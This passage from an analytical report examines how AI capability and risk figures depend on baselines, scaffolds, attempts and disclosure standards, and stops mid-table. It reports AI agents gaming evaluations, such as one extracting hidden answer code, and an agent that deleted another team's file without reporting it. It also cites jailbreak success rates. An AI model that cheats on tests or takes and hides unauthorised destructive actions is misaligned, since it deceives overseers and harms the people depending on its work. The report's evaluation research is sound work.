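Anthropic described its decision on Mythos 5 as much less clear than those on previous models. It then judged Mythos 5.1 to be below CB-2 too, because the model had improved only modestly and still had weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement. The model also made mistakes that took considerable expertise to catch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treats that model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, partly because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and hadn't improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

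The evidence behind these decisions often lacked a comparison group working without AI. In an exercise for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave AI to two teams that included specialists in the subject and three teams of general microbiologists. Graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This suggests that AI helped the generalists catch up, but the exercise can't show by how much because neither kind of team was also tested without it.

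Anthropic judged in November that Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results of its latest exercise in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Participants who said they couldn't have finished within the 16-hour limit without AI filled 27 of the 32 places in two scenarios. But no report so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

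Nobody observed the baseline in these estimates. The graders had to imagine how long the work would take without AI, and the participants had to imagine doing it themselves. Such judgments call for caution, because in Hong and colleagues' trial, people in the internet-only group became more convinced over the weeks that AI would have helped them, while people who had AI became less convinced that it did. The 16-hour limit also matters, because a team that can't finish in 16 hours might still finish in three weeks.

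*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably didn't reach CB-2, but criticises how much the decision relied on the opinions of a few experts. Only three experts rated the model's help with chemical weapons. Two compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0 out of 4. Replacing one of the three could change the overall impression.

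The reviewers also found an unequal comparison in one of the automated tests. Human experts had two to three hours for the task, while the model had two hours of tool use and could process a million tokens. The reviewers estimated that the humans had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. If so, the test may have understated the model's ability relative to the experts. They also objected that Anthropic hadn't disclosed any independent assessment of these risks.

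### The marginal-risk argument

A developer can make the marginal-risk argument, which is that a release should be judged by how much risk it adds to what is already available. If attackers can already get the same help from another company's model, withholding a new one denies useful research to everyone else and does little to stop an attack. Like consequential carbon accounting, this approach compares what happens with the release to what would happen without it.

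The weakness is that the baseline rises with each release. In an invented example, 2% of novices complete a dangerous task with the internet alone. Companies then release four models in turn, each multiplying the success rate by 1.5. Every company has promised to restrict any model that at least doubles an attacker's chances.

| Release | Success rate | Ratio to the best existing tool | Ratio to the internet alone |
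|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Second | 4.5% | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Third | 6.8% | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Fourth | 10.1% | 1.5 | 5.1 |

If each company uses the best existing tool as its baseline, none breaks its promise, even though the releases together multiply the success rate by five. If every company had used the internet alone as its baseline, the promise would have applied from the second release onward.

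Two companies can also use this argument at the same time to excuse their releases. For example, each might have a model that would raise the success rate from 2% to 6%, with access to both no better than access to one. Each company can correctly say that its own release has zero marginal uplift as long as the other goes ahead. But the two releases together have an uplift of 4 points, because the rate would stay at 2% if neither company released its model. Fixing this takes an agreement between the companies or a regulator that looks at the total, since neither company can fix it by measuring its own model more carefully.

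Even for a single release, the argument works only if the baseline reflects what attackers can use. The baseline should include a rival model that anyone can download and whose safeguards are easy to remove. A rival that blocks nearly all dangerous requests gives attackers much less help, however well it performs in a test with its safeguards off. Comparing both models with safeguards off could therefore make a release look harmless when the rival's safeguards work and the new model's don't.

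When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, it avoided a moving baseline in principle by measuring uplift relative to what people could do with the tools of 2023. But people who have used chatbots for years may have lost some of their skill at searching without them, which would inflate the uplift. A comparison with 2023 is useful for estimating the total risk from AI, but it doesn't show whether delaying today's release would make anyone safer. A moving baseline is useful for judging the effect of a single decision like that.

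Anthropic has used both. One of its trials for Mythos Preview gave all ten participants the model, and a result counted as notable only if it could be distinguished from those of earlier models. The decision on Opus 5.5 also relied partly on its similarity to Mythos 5.1. This is a reasonable way to save effort, because a new model that is hardly better than one below the threshold is probably below it too. But the inference gets weaker each time a company repeats it, especially if the first judgement was close.

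CB-2 limits this drift because it refers to the ability of world-leading specialists, which doesn't rise when a competitor releases a model. Anthropic also based its case only partly on comparisons between models, since it had evidence that specific weaknesses remained.

Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2 but wrote of its steady improvement, "The frog continues to boil". Mowshowitz expects that a model will eventually bring a step change, or that someone will find a way around the failures that currently hold models back, and doubts that the present method would catch this in advance. Mowshowitz also asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold.

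For Mythos Preview, Anthropic set a rule that it would consider CB-2 plausible if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, gave the model the top score for uplift. No expert gave it that score. Such a rule is hard to reinterpret after the results come in, but it covers only what the experts manage to do with the model before its release. If users later build software that corrects the model's poor judgement, its uplift could rise sharply without any new model for the company to test.

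## What a capability score includes

A benchmark score depends on the model, its scaffold (the software around it) and tools, the computing budget, the number of attempts, the rule for what counts as success, and the set of tasks. Headlines about a score usually name only the model.

Vals AI, a company that tests models, publishes more of the configuration than most. In one of its AI research tasks, an agent has 24 hours to experiment on one graphics chip, without internet access, and write a program that compresses a body of text. Claude Fable 5.2, at maximum effort in the Claude Code scaffold, compressed the text to 1.2505 bits per byte of the original and cost $443. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at high effort in the Antigravity scaffold, compressed it to 1.3476 bits per byte and cost $113. Claude compressed the text further, but the two runs also differed in scaffold, effort setting and spending.

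For this task, Vals AI counts the size of the compressed text, the decompression program and any software that program needs. If it counted only the compressed text, an agent could store the original text inside the decompression program and get a nearly perfect score.

### One model in several scaffolds

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) tested 9 models with different scaffolds on 9 benchmarks of coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. The study also varied reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts, and found that higher effort lowered accuracy in most runs. A developer trying to measure the most a model can do may therefore miss its best performance by testing only at the highest setting.

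*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), a later analysis of the same leaderboard, covers 29,923 runs with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. These runs can only partly separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold. Agent tests are expensive, so many combinations of model and scaffold have not been tried, and only nine of the models appear on every benchmark.

Suppose model A scores 60% in scaffold X and model B scores 50% in scaffold Y. The ten-point gap could come from the models or the scaffolds. If a third model has run in both scaffolds and scored 12 points higher in X, the scaffold probably explains the whole gap, and B may be slightly better than A. But this assumes that X helps every model equally, which is doubtful if a company designed X for its own models. Adding more tasks would reduce the random error in the scores but wouldn't show whether that assumption holds.

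Some products combine several models or several copies of one. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that Sol scored 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, compared with 88.0 for the older GPT-5.5. Sol ran as a single model in that test. OpenAI also offers an "ultra mode" that delegates parts of the work, and a score in that mode measures a different system. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that a widely cited index scores Sol and Claude Fable 5 as deployed systems with fallbacks, meaning another model can answer when the main one doesn't. That score is useful to a customer because it measures the product on sale, but it is less useful to a safety evaluator, who needs to know what the main model could do if someone removed its safeguards.

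### Repeated attempts

Suppose an agent has a probability *p* of solving a task in one attempt. If attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

*1 − (1 − p)^k*

If an agent has probability *p* of succeeding on each independent attempt, the chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.2, that chance is 20% for one attempt, 67% for five and 99% for twenty. A company could publish any of these figures for the same agent.

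Independence fails when some tasks are much harder than others. The table compares three invented benchmarks on which an agent averages 20% with one attempt:

| Attempts | Every task has a 20% chance | Half the tasks have a 40% chance, half have none | A fifth always succeed, the rest never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% | 20% |
| 20 | 99% | 50% | 20% |

Putting the average success rate into the formula overstates the benefit of retrying when tasks vary in difficulty. The formula can also understate that benefit, because an agent that sees why it failed may do better next time.

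Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt. A hacker knows when an exploit has worked, so if each attempt has a 20% chance and the attempts are independent, twenty of them will almost certainly include a success the hacker can use. A manager with twenty market analyses, four of them sound, may not be able to tell which four, and picking one at random still gives a 20% chance of a sound one.

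The number of attempts matters just as much for safeguards. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It gives a 1.4% chance that one attempt will get past the chemical-weapons safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

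In Gray Swan's public contests, people try to break models' safeguards. The 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, an average of about 1,260 each. The success rate was 2.8% per attempt but 26% per participant, because 1,179 people succeeded at least once. If everyone had tried equally often with the same chance of success, practically everyone would have succeeded at least once, so some participants must have been more skilled or much more persistent than others.

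### Which reliability to report

METR, an independent evaluator, summarises a model's ability at software tasks as a "time horizon", the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. To find it, METR records how long human programmers take over each task and fits a curve relating that time to the model's chance of success. According to Understanding AI, the time horizon was about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and about 3 hours for GPT-5 in 2025. These times measure how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the agent works on them.

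METR also publishes the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. These are its estimates for three models released between December 2025 and February 2026:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 h 34 min | 55 min | 7 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 6 h 30 min | 47 min | 8 |

Opus 4.6's lead over GPT-5.2 depends on the reliability required. Its horizon is 82% longer at 50% reliability, but only 27% longer at 80%.

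METR's curve is logistic, so each tenfold cut in task length multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. For Opus 4.6, that factor is 4. The odds are 1:1 at its 12-hour horizon and 4:1 on tasks a tenth as long, and they would be 16:1 on tasks of about 7 minutes. The curve therefore predicts that the model would fail about one 7-minute task in 17.

An attacker who can check the result and try again may need only 50% reliability, or less, while a company that wants to stop checking an agent's work needs far more than 80%.

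### Passing the tests and passing review

Most coding benchmarks run an agent's code through automatic tests. METR (2025) gave an agent a small set of real software tasks from its trial with experienced developers. The agent's code often passed every test but very rarely passed manual review. Tests check whether code behaves correctly in the cases they cover, while a reviewer also judges whether other people can maintain it.

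Agents' performance on research tasks shows a similar split. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, who gave leading agents the central questions from two unpublished conference papers. The agents had six days, a virtual machine, graphics chips and thousands of dollars of computing, and they completed the engineering without human help. The original researchers graded the resulting papers 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, because the agents made no substantial progress on the questions. The agents misjudged what a publishable paper needs and responded unimaginatively to flaws in their research designs.

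An evaluator who counted working code would have called both projects successes. The reviewers' standard suits the claim that AI can do research, but an employer could still learn from counting working code that a researcher could hand over much of the programming. Two projects are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the graders had written the human papers, so they may have been harder to please than a stranger.

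### When the agent cheats

An agent can also pass a test by cheating. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher cheating rate than in any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold, and calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

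| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

Counting cheating as failure is METR's normal method, and it is the right one for a customer who wants honest work. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it properly, so 11.3 hours may understate Sol's ability. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from Sol's other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

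Cheating raises the capability scores of more than one model. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and checked every transcript. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but it fell to 26.1% when cheated passes counted as failures. Leaving those attempts out of the total would give about 31%. Some models' scores were up to five times as high as their honest success rates.

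The prompt's wording is also part of the configuration. Kouremetis repeated the tasks with instructions not to cheat. The strictest version, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned of automatic failure, reduced the average cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four of the models cheated more.

Earlier audits of cybersecurity tests found far less cheating, but not all of them used the same denominator. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of passes, and an audit he cites found it in 3.4% of passes, so those two figures can be compared. He also cites a review by NIST, the US standards agency, that found cheating in 0.3% of all logs. The nearest equivalent in his own data is about 15% of all runs, because the 37.1% covers only runs that passed. That is still about fifty times the NIST figure, and different models and detection methods could both contribute to the gap. NIST warns that its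 figures show what its tool detected and may miss cases. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, treats its own cheating rates as lower bounds for the same reason.

What counts as cheating depends on what the test is meant to represent. Many of the models that Kouremetis tested searched the internet for published solutions. Real hackers search the internet too, so searching alone isn't unrealistic. Under NIST's definition, an agent cheats if it uses information that wouldn't be available in the situation the test imitates. Using a write-up of a known vulnerability would therefore be allowed, but using an answer key for the exercise wouldn't, because no real target has one.

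Gray Swan measures cheating separately from ability. It gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios, and the published rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report it. A benchmark that measured only free space would have counted this run as a success.

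| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and bottom of the table are large enough to trust. Smaller differences are less certain, since the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. A separate rate like this helps a buyer choose an agent, but it can't correct a score on another benchmark, where the opportunities to cheat are different.

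### How far behind are open-weight models?

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it without the developer's supervision and remove its safeguards, so governments want to know how soon closed models' abilities will become available to everyone. The usual method is to take the best open model's score on a set of tasks, find the date when the best closed model first reached that score, and count the time since.

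In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on general benchmark scores. In October, however, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cybersecurity gap at six to seven months.

Epoch AI's general index allows a fairer comparison, since Epoch AI also produced the cybersecurity figure. It found that open models had trailed by an average of four months on the index since January 2026. The gap is two to three months longer on cybersecurity. The other month or so of the difference from Raschka comes from using a different set of general scores and from comparing one day with an average over most of a year. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the choice of tasks.

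Other estimates fit this pattern, though the cybersecurity figures vary. Mozilla used METR's software tasks to calculate a gap of about 4.4 months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

| Estimate | Tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
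| Mozilla, September 2026 | Software | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

Whether the tasks are public also matters. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. One plausible reason is that public questions end up in training data. The private and public benchmarks also tested different abilities, so keeping the questions private may not explain the whole difference.

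Trends are just as sensitive to the choice of benchmark. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extended the trend on one popular index and found the gap would reach zero on that date. Dborin didn't take the forecast seriously, because the average gap across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On that date, Raschka's figure for the gap was three months.

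A gap in months also depends on how fast the leading models improve. Epoch AI's average gap of four months between open and closed models corresponds to 8 points on its index, or 2 points a month. If closed models began to gain 4 points a month and open models stayed 8 points behind, the gap would shrink to two months.

The cybersecurity figure is the better guide for a government planning its defences against hacking. A firm choosing an office assistant can use the general one. A US agency that can't use Chinese models would need a different figure, because Raschka puts the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind. All of these estimates compare released models, so the gap to the models leading companies are testing internally is longer.

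None of these figures shows whether open models are already capable enough to do damage. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM 5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update. It makes little difference to those users how many months earlier a closed model could have done the same.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A month earlier, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* had reported a much less impressive result. When models were asked to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%.

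METR measured a company, including its staff, growing supply of chips and AI tools, while Epoch AI measured AI working on its own. METR's figure is a rate of improvement over about a year, and Epoch AI's is the size of one invention. METR also looked mainly at tasks with clear answers, whereas the work Epoch AI covered, inventing a training method, is open-ended.

Both results can be true, as an invented example shows. Suppose researchers spend half their time on engineering and half on deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI makes the engineering ten times as fast and does nothing for the other half, the same project takes 55% of the time, so research goes 1.8 times as fast even though AI has contributed no ideas. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents did the engineering but failed at the research, is consistent with this. So is the compression task at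 Vals AI, which has one clear goal and on which Fable 5.2 came within 1% of the specialised compression program that the company uses as a reference.

In this example, even if AI made the engineering instantaneous, research could go only twice as fast until AI helped with the other half. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Epoch AI's result suggests that the need for original ideas could become a bottleneck. The two measurements are compatible, but they point to different expectations about how long the acceleration can continue.

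METR's estimate also depends on which models it includes and how it analyses the benchmarks. It is based on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

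METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would have added about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the pace would have risen to about 1.2. On this calculation, AI made research about 1.6 times as fast, so "AI has doubled the speed of AI research" would be an overstatement even if METR's central estimate is right.

Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Both statements are accurate, but readers of the rounded public figure would be unlikely to guess that the indicator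 was so close to 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

The task set can also shift in a randomised trial. METR (2026) ran one in which developers proposed tasks from their own work without knowing whether they would be allowed to use AI for them. One developer said they left out tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, because doing them by hand would be so painful. AI saves the most time on those tasks, so a trial without them will underestimate its benefit. This problem gets worse as the tools improve, because developers then lose more by working without them.

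METR's company-wide figure is more useful to a regulator who wants to know how soon more dangerous models might arrive, because faster progress leaves less time to prepare whether or not AI has its own ideas. Epoch AI's test is more relevant to whether a company could run its research without people. METR evaluated Sol in June and concluded that the model wouldn't make fully automated AI research possible.

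### Whole projects

The Remote Labor Index includes much more in its score than most benchmarks do. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, using freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to complete. An agent receives the brief and the client's files and has to produce the finished work. Evaluators then judge whether it is at least as good as what the professional delivered. The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the index was introduced. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% at high effort, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

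The score rose sixteenfold in 13 months on a test that an agent can't pass by completing only the easy steps. This is strong evidence that AI can now do a large share of such projects from start to finish. The score measures complete systems, so better scaffolds and larger computing budgets may have contributed to the rise, along with better models.

The index still leaves out much paid work. It begins when the brief is ready and ends when the agent delivers the files, so it doesn't cover finding the client, working out what they want or making changes after they have seen a draft. It also excludes jobs that depend on colleagues, long-term responsibility or physical presence. A score of 41.3% therefore doesn't mean that AI can replace 41.3% of freelancers, much less of all workers.

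The score also counts projects rather than money. Suppose agents complete 40 out of 100 projects, worth $100 each, and fail at the other 60, worth $1,000 each. They complete 40% of the projects but earn only about 6% of the total pay. Someone also has to check the work to find the failures. Suppose every project takes a professional equally long, and a professional redoes the 60 failures from scratch. If checking a project takes a tenth as long as doing it, giving all 100 to an agent still saves time. If checking takes half as long, using the agent takes more time than having professionals do everything.

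### The case for narrow benchmarks

Broad measures like these are slow and expensive. Kirgis and colleagues needed six days, thousands of dollars and the judgement of expert researchers to get two results. METR's assessment of Anthropic took more than eleven weeks. By contrast, Kapoor and Stroebl's runs cost less than $2 each on average. Anyone can repeat an automatically scored benchmark on the day a model comes out, with the same tasks and the same rule for success, and compare the result with last year's. A drop in score is also much easier to explain on a narrow task.

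This is a good argument for comparing models on narrow benchmarks, provided the rest of the configuration stays fixed. It is weaker once the leading models score close to the maximum. Sol's 0.8-point lead over GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench, for example, is little evidence of which is more useful. A benchmark can also be cheap and repeatable without measuring real work, because it can consistently give high scores to code that no reviewer would accept.

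Evaluators can avoid most of the review work by checking only a sample. Suppose an agent passes the automatic tests on 800 out of 1,000 tasks. Reviewers check a random 50 of those passes and accept 20, or 40%. The best estimate is that they would accept about 320 of the 800 passes, which lowers the score from 80% to 32%. With only 50 reviews, the true score could plausibly be from about 21% to 43%, but even 43% is far below 80%. Evaluators would need a new sample for each new model, because a model that has improved at passing tests may not have improved as much at writing code that people want to keep.

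## What existing standards and rules require to be disclosed

Several standards require anyone reporting a figure to state what they counted, but each covers only one kind of figure, and most are voluntary. The oldest come from environmental accounting and medicine, while those for AI evaluations date from 2025 and 2026.

### Life-cycle assessment

ISO 14044, the detailed standard for life-cycle assessment, requires analysts to state the study's purpose, audience, functional unit and system boundary. They must also explain each omission and give the cut-off rule, the threshold of mass, energy or environmental significance below which they ignored flows.

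The standard sometimes requires a sensitivity analysis, which recalculates the result under a different assumption. For example, it requires one when there are several reasonable ways to divide an impact among products, so an analyst who attributed a reservoir's evaporation partly to electricity and partly to irrigation would have to show the result of another division. A public claim that one product is better than a competitor's requires both a sensitivity analysis and a review by a panel.

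ISO 14044 requires a study that compares two systems to report any difference between their boundaries. Google's Gemini study wasn't an ISO 14044 assessment, so this rule didn't require Google to state that the 50 mL estimate for GPT-3 included water used at power plants while its own 0.26 mL estimate didn't.

ISO 14044 lets the analyst choose the boundary and unit. If the results are shared with anyone who did not commission or carry out the study, the standard requires a report for those readers, but the report can omit confidential data.

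### Two totals for the same electricity

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol's Scope 2 rules are unusual because they can require two emissions totals for the same purchased electricity. According to the Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026), a company must report a location-based total and, if it has information about its electricity contracts, a market-based total too.

These rules apply to a company's yearly inventory, not to figures for a single product, so Google could publish just the market-based emissions of a Gemini prompt without breaking them. They also don't cover Google's customers, whose emissions from using AI fall in Scope 3. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* notes that there is no convention for how a provider should pass either figure to a customer.

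The GHG Protocol's market-based method currently lets a company match its electricity use with clean power over a whole year. The Protocol's proposed revision would require large organisations to match it hour by hour, with power that could plausibly reach them.

A hypothetical data centre uses 1 megawatt-hour of electricity every hour, or 24 a day. Its owner buys 24 megawatt-hours of solar power a day, all generated in eight hours. Under annual matching, the data centre's market-based emissions are zero. Under hourly matching, the solar power covers only the 8 megawatt-hours used during those eight hours, because the surplus can't count towards electricity used at night. If each of the other 16 megawatt-hours counts as 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the market-based total is 6.4 tonnes a day.

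Nearly 1,100 people and organisations responded to the consultation. Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul* reports that only 22% of respondents, and 12% of businesses, strongly favoured hourly matching. Opponents feared that it would discourage companies from buying clean power at all. Supporters argued that claims should reflect when and where a company uses electricity, and some also wanted to count only newer clean-energy projects.

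In July 2026 the GHG Protocol's standards board responded by asking for more work on several market-based approaches. The revision will also become part of a project, announced by GHG Protocol (2026), to merge its corporate standards with ISO 14064-1, the equivalent ISO standard. GHG Protocol plans to consult on a draft in the second quarter of 2027, and ESG Dive reports that the final version is due in the fourth quarter of 2028. The Scope 2 revision had been due in 2027, so companies will probably use the 2015 rules for longer than planned.

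The merged standard may also require more than two totals. Under one proposal, companies would publish their physical emissions, their market-based emissions, and a separate estimate, made with consequential methods, of how their actions and investments changed emissions. Readers could then see how much the attributional and consequential results differ.

### One AI bill, several footprints

*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, published in August 2026 by a team led by John Bistline of the carbon-accounting company Watershed, applies these ideas to companies that buy AI services. Its boundary includes training, AI accelerators, host computers, idle capacity, data-centre overhead and a share of the emissions from making the hardware, but not users' own devices. The unit is a million tokens, and companies report electricity alongside emissions.

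The framework offers three methods, called tiers, for companies with different amounts of data. The Spend Tier multiplies the amount a company pays for AI by an average emission rate per dollar. The Activity Tier starts from the number of tokens, and the Provider Tier uses the AI provider's own emission figures. The paper applies all three to an invented financial firm that spends $100,000 a year on a leading model and uses 17.6 billion tokens:

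| Method | Main inputs | Location-based (tonnes) | Market-based (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend Tier | Dollars, sector average | 13.4 (single figure) | None |
| Activity Tier, simplified | Total tokens, national grid | 9.1 | None |
| Activity Tier, detailed | Input and output tokens, regional grid | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| Provider Tier | Google's published figures | 4.5 | 3.2 |

The highest figure is about four times the lowest. The spend-based figure is high because its rate of 0.134 kg per dollar covers the whole data-processing industry, including cheap web hosting. Leading AI models cost more per unit of electricity, so a dollar spent on them causes fewer emissions. The firm's reported emissions would also halve if the provider halved its prices, even if the firm used the same amount of electricity. Llopis-Garcia found that spend-based estimates were 1.7 to 12.3 times as high as physical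 estimates for the same purchase.

Both versions of the Activity Tier cover the same activities, so the drop from 9.1 to 5.4 tonnes comes from the inputs, mainly the assumed electricity per 1,000 tokens, which falls from 0.80 Wh to an average of 0.48 Wh. The paper's summary gives the Activity Tier's range as 3.7 to 5.4 tonnes, which leaves out the simplified version's 9.1 tonnes.

The example also departs from the framework's own boundary rule, which puts training on a separate line, by including about 1.8 tonnes for training in each total based on tokens. Without training, the detailed Activity Tier total falls to about 3.6 tonnes (location-based) or 1.9 tonnes (market-based), and the Provider Tier total falls to about 2.7 or 1.4 tonnes. The Provider Tier is meant to be the most precise, but the example applies Gemini's figures to an unnamed model.

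A company following the framework should label spend-based results as provisional and replace them when it gets better data. The framework also suggests what providers should publish, giving the highest priority to the model, the electricity per token, emissions by both methods and the region where the model runs. Reporting water use is optional, and the suggested measure covers only water used on site, so a provider could follow the whole list without disclosing the water used at power plants.

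Providers can choose which of these fields to publish. Bistline's team argues that disclosure is in providers' interest, because outside tests can greatly overstate a commercial service's energy use. Providers whose models use more energy than the framework's default have less incentive to disclose, since doing so would raise their customers' reported emissions.

According to Llopis-Garcia, the largest EU companies must report emissions from significant parts of their supply chains, and under revised standards they will report purchased cloud computing separately where it applies. But no rule requires AI providers to tell these companies the emissions or energy use per token. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document energy consumption for the authorities, though Llopis-Garcia interprets this requirement as mainly covering training.

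### Evaluations

The most detailed reporting standard for AI evaluations, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), covers only benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. It sets out 28 criteria, each with a minimum level for partial credit and a higher level for full credit. A report must include the model version, the active safeguards, the tools and scaffold, the number of questions, and any departure from the benchmark's recommended method.

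STREAM also requires developers to compare a model's results with a human baseline, such as experts' scores, or to explain why one would be unsuitable and give another comparison. They must also report results under alternative conditions or state that they didn't test any. In STREAM's invented example, a model scores 47.3% in the standard set-up, 52.6% with additional scaffolding, and 63.7% when it also has more computing resources and the best of five attempts counts. A reader who saw only one of these scores couldn't tell how much it depended on the set-up.

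Under STREAM, developers may leave out dangerous details if they give those details to an independent body that vouches for them. A flawed evaluation can still meet every criterion, because STREAM measures only whether readers have enough information to find the flaws. The standard offers only preliminary guidance on trials that measure misuse uplift.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is broader but less specific. Companies that sign it agree to run evaluations that are internally valid, relevant to real conditions, and reproducible. They report on each model to the EU's AI Office, but they have to publish a summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the public may never see the details needed to reproduce a test.

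Government institutes have also published voluntary guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft that was open for comment until 31 March 2026. In July, an international network of nine countries and the EU published more guidance.

In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to define what they are measuring, acknowledge what they exclude and consider a human or AI baseline. It also advises them to record each change they make to the procedure as they go, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

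The guidance covers automated tests that use existing benchmarks. It leaves out human uplift trials and safeguard tests, and refers readers elsewhere for AI agents' scaffolds and tools. Many of the scores that depend most on how the test is configured therefore fall outside its main scope.

### Trials and incidents

Medical researchers have used CONSORT, a checklist for reporting randomised trials, since 1996. It requires them to describe what each group received, how many people they analysed in each group, and how many they lost or excluded and why. For outcomes that either happen or don't, they should report both the difference and the ratio between the groups' rates. An AI company that followed this rule and announced that a model tripled novices' success rate would also have to give the change in percentage points.

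The OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents, published in 2025, standardises descriptions of individual events. Its 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, include what happened and how severe the harm was. This makes reports easier to compare, but they still lack the denominator needed to calculate an incident rate.

### Where the gaps are

| Standard | Exclusions | Baseline | Denominator | Configuration | Alternative result |
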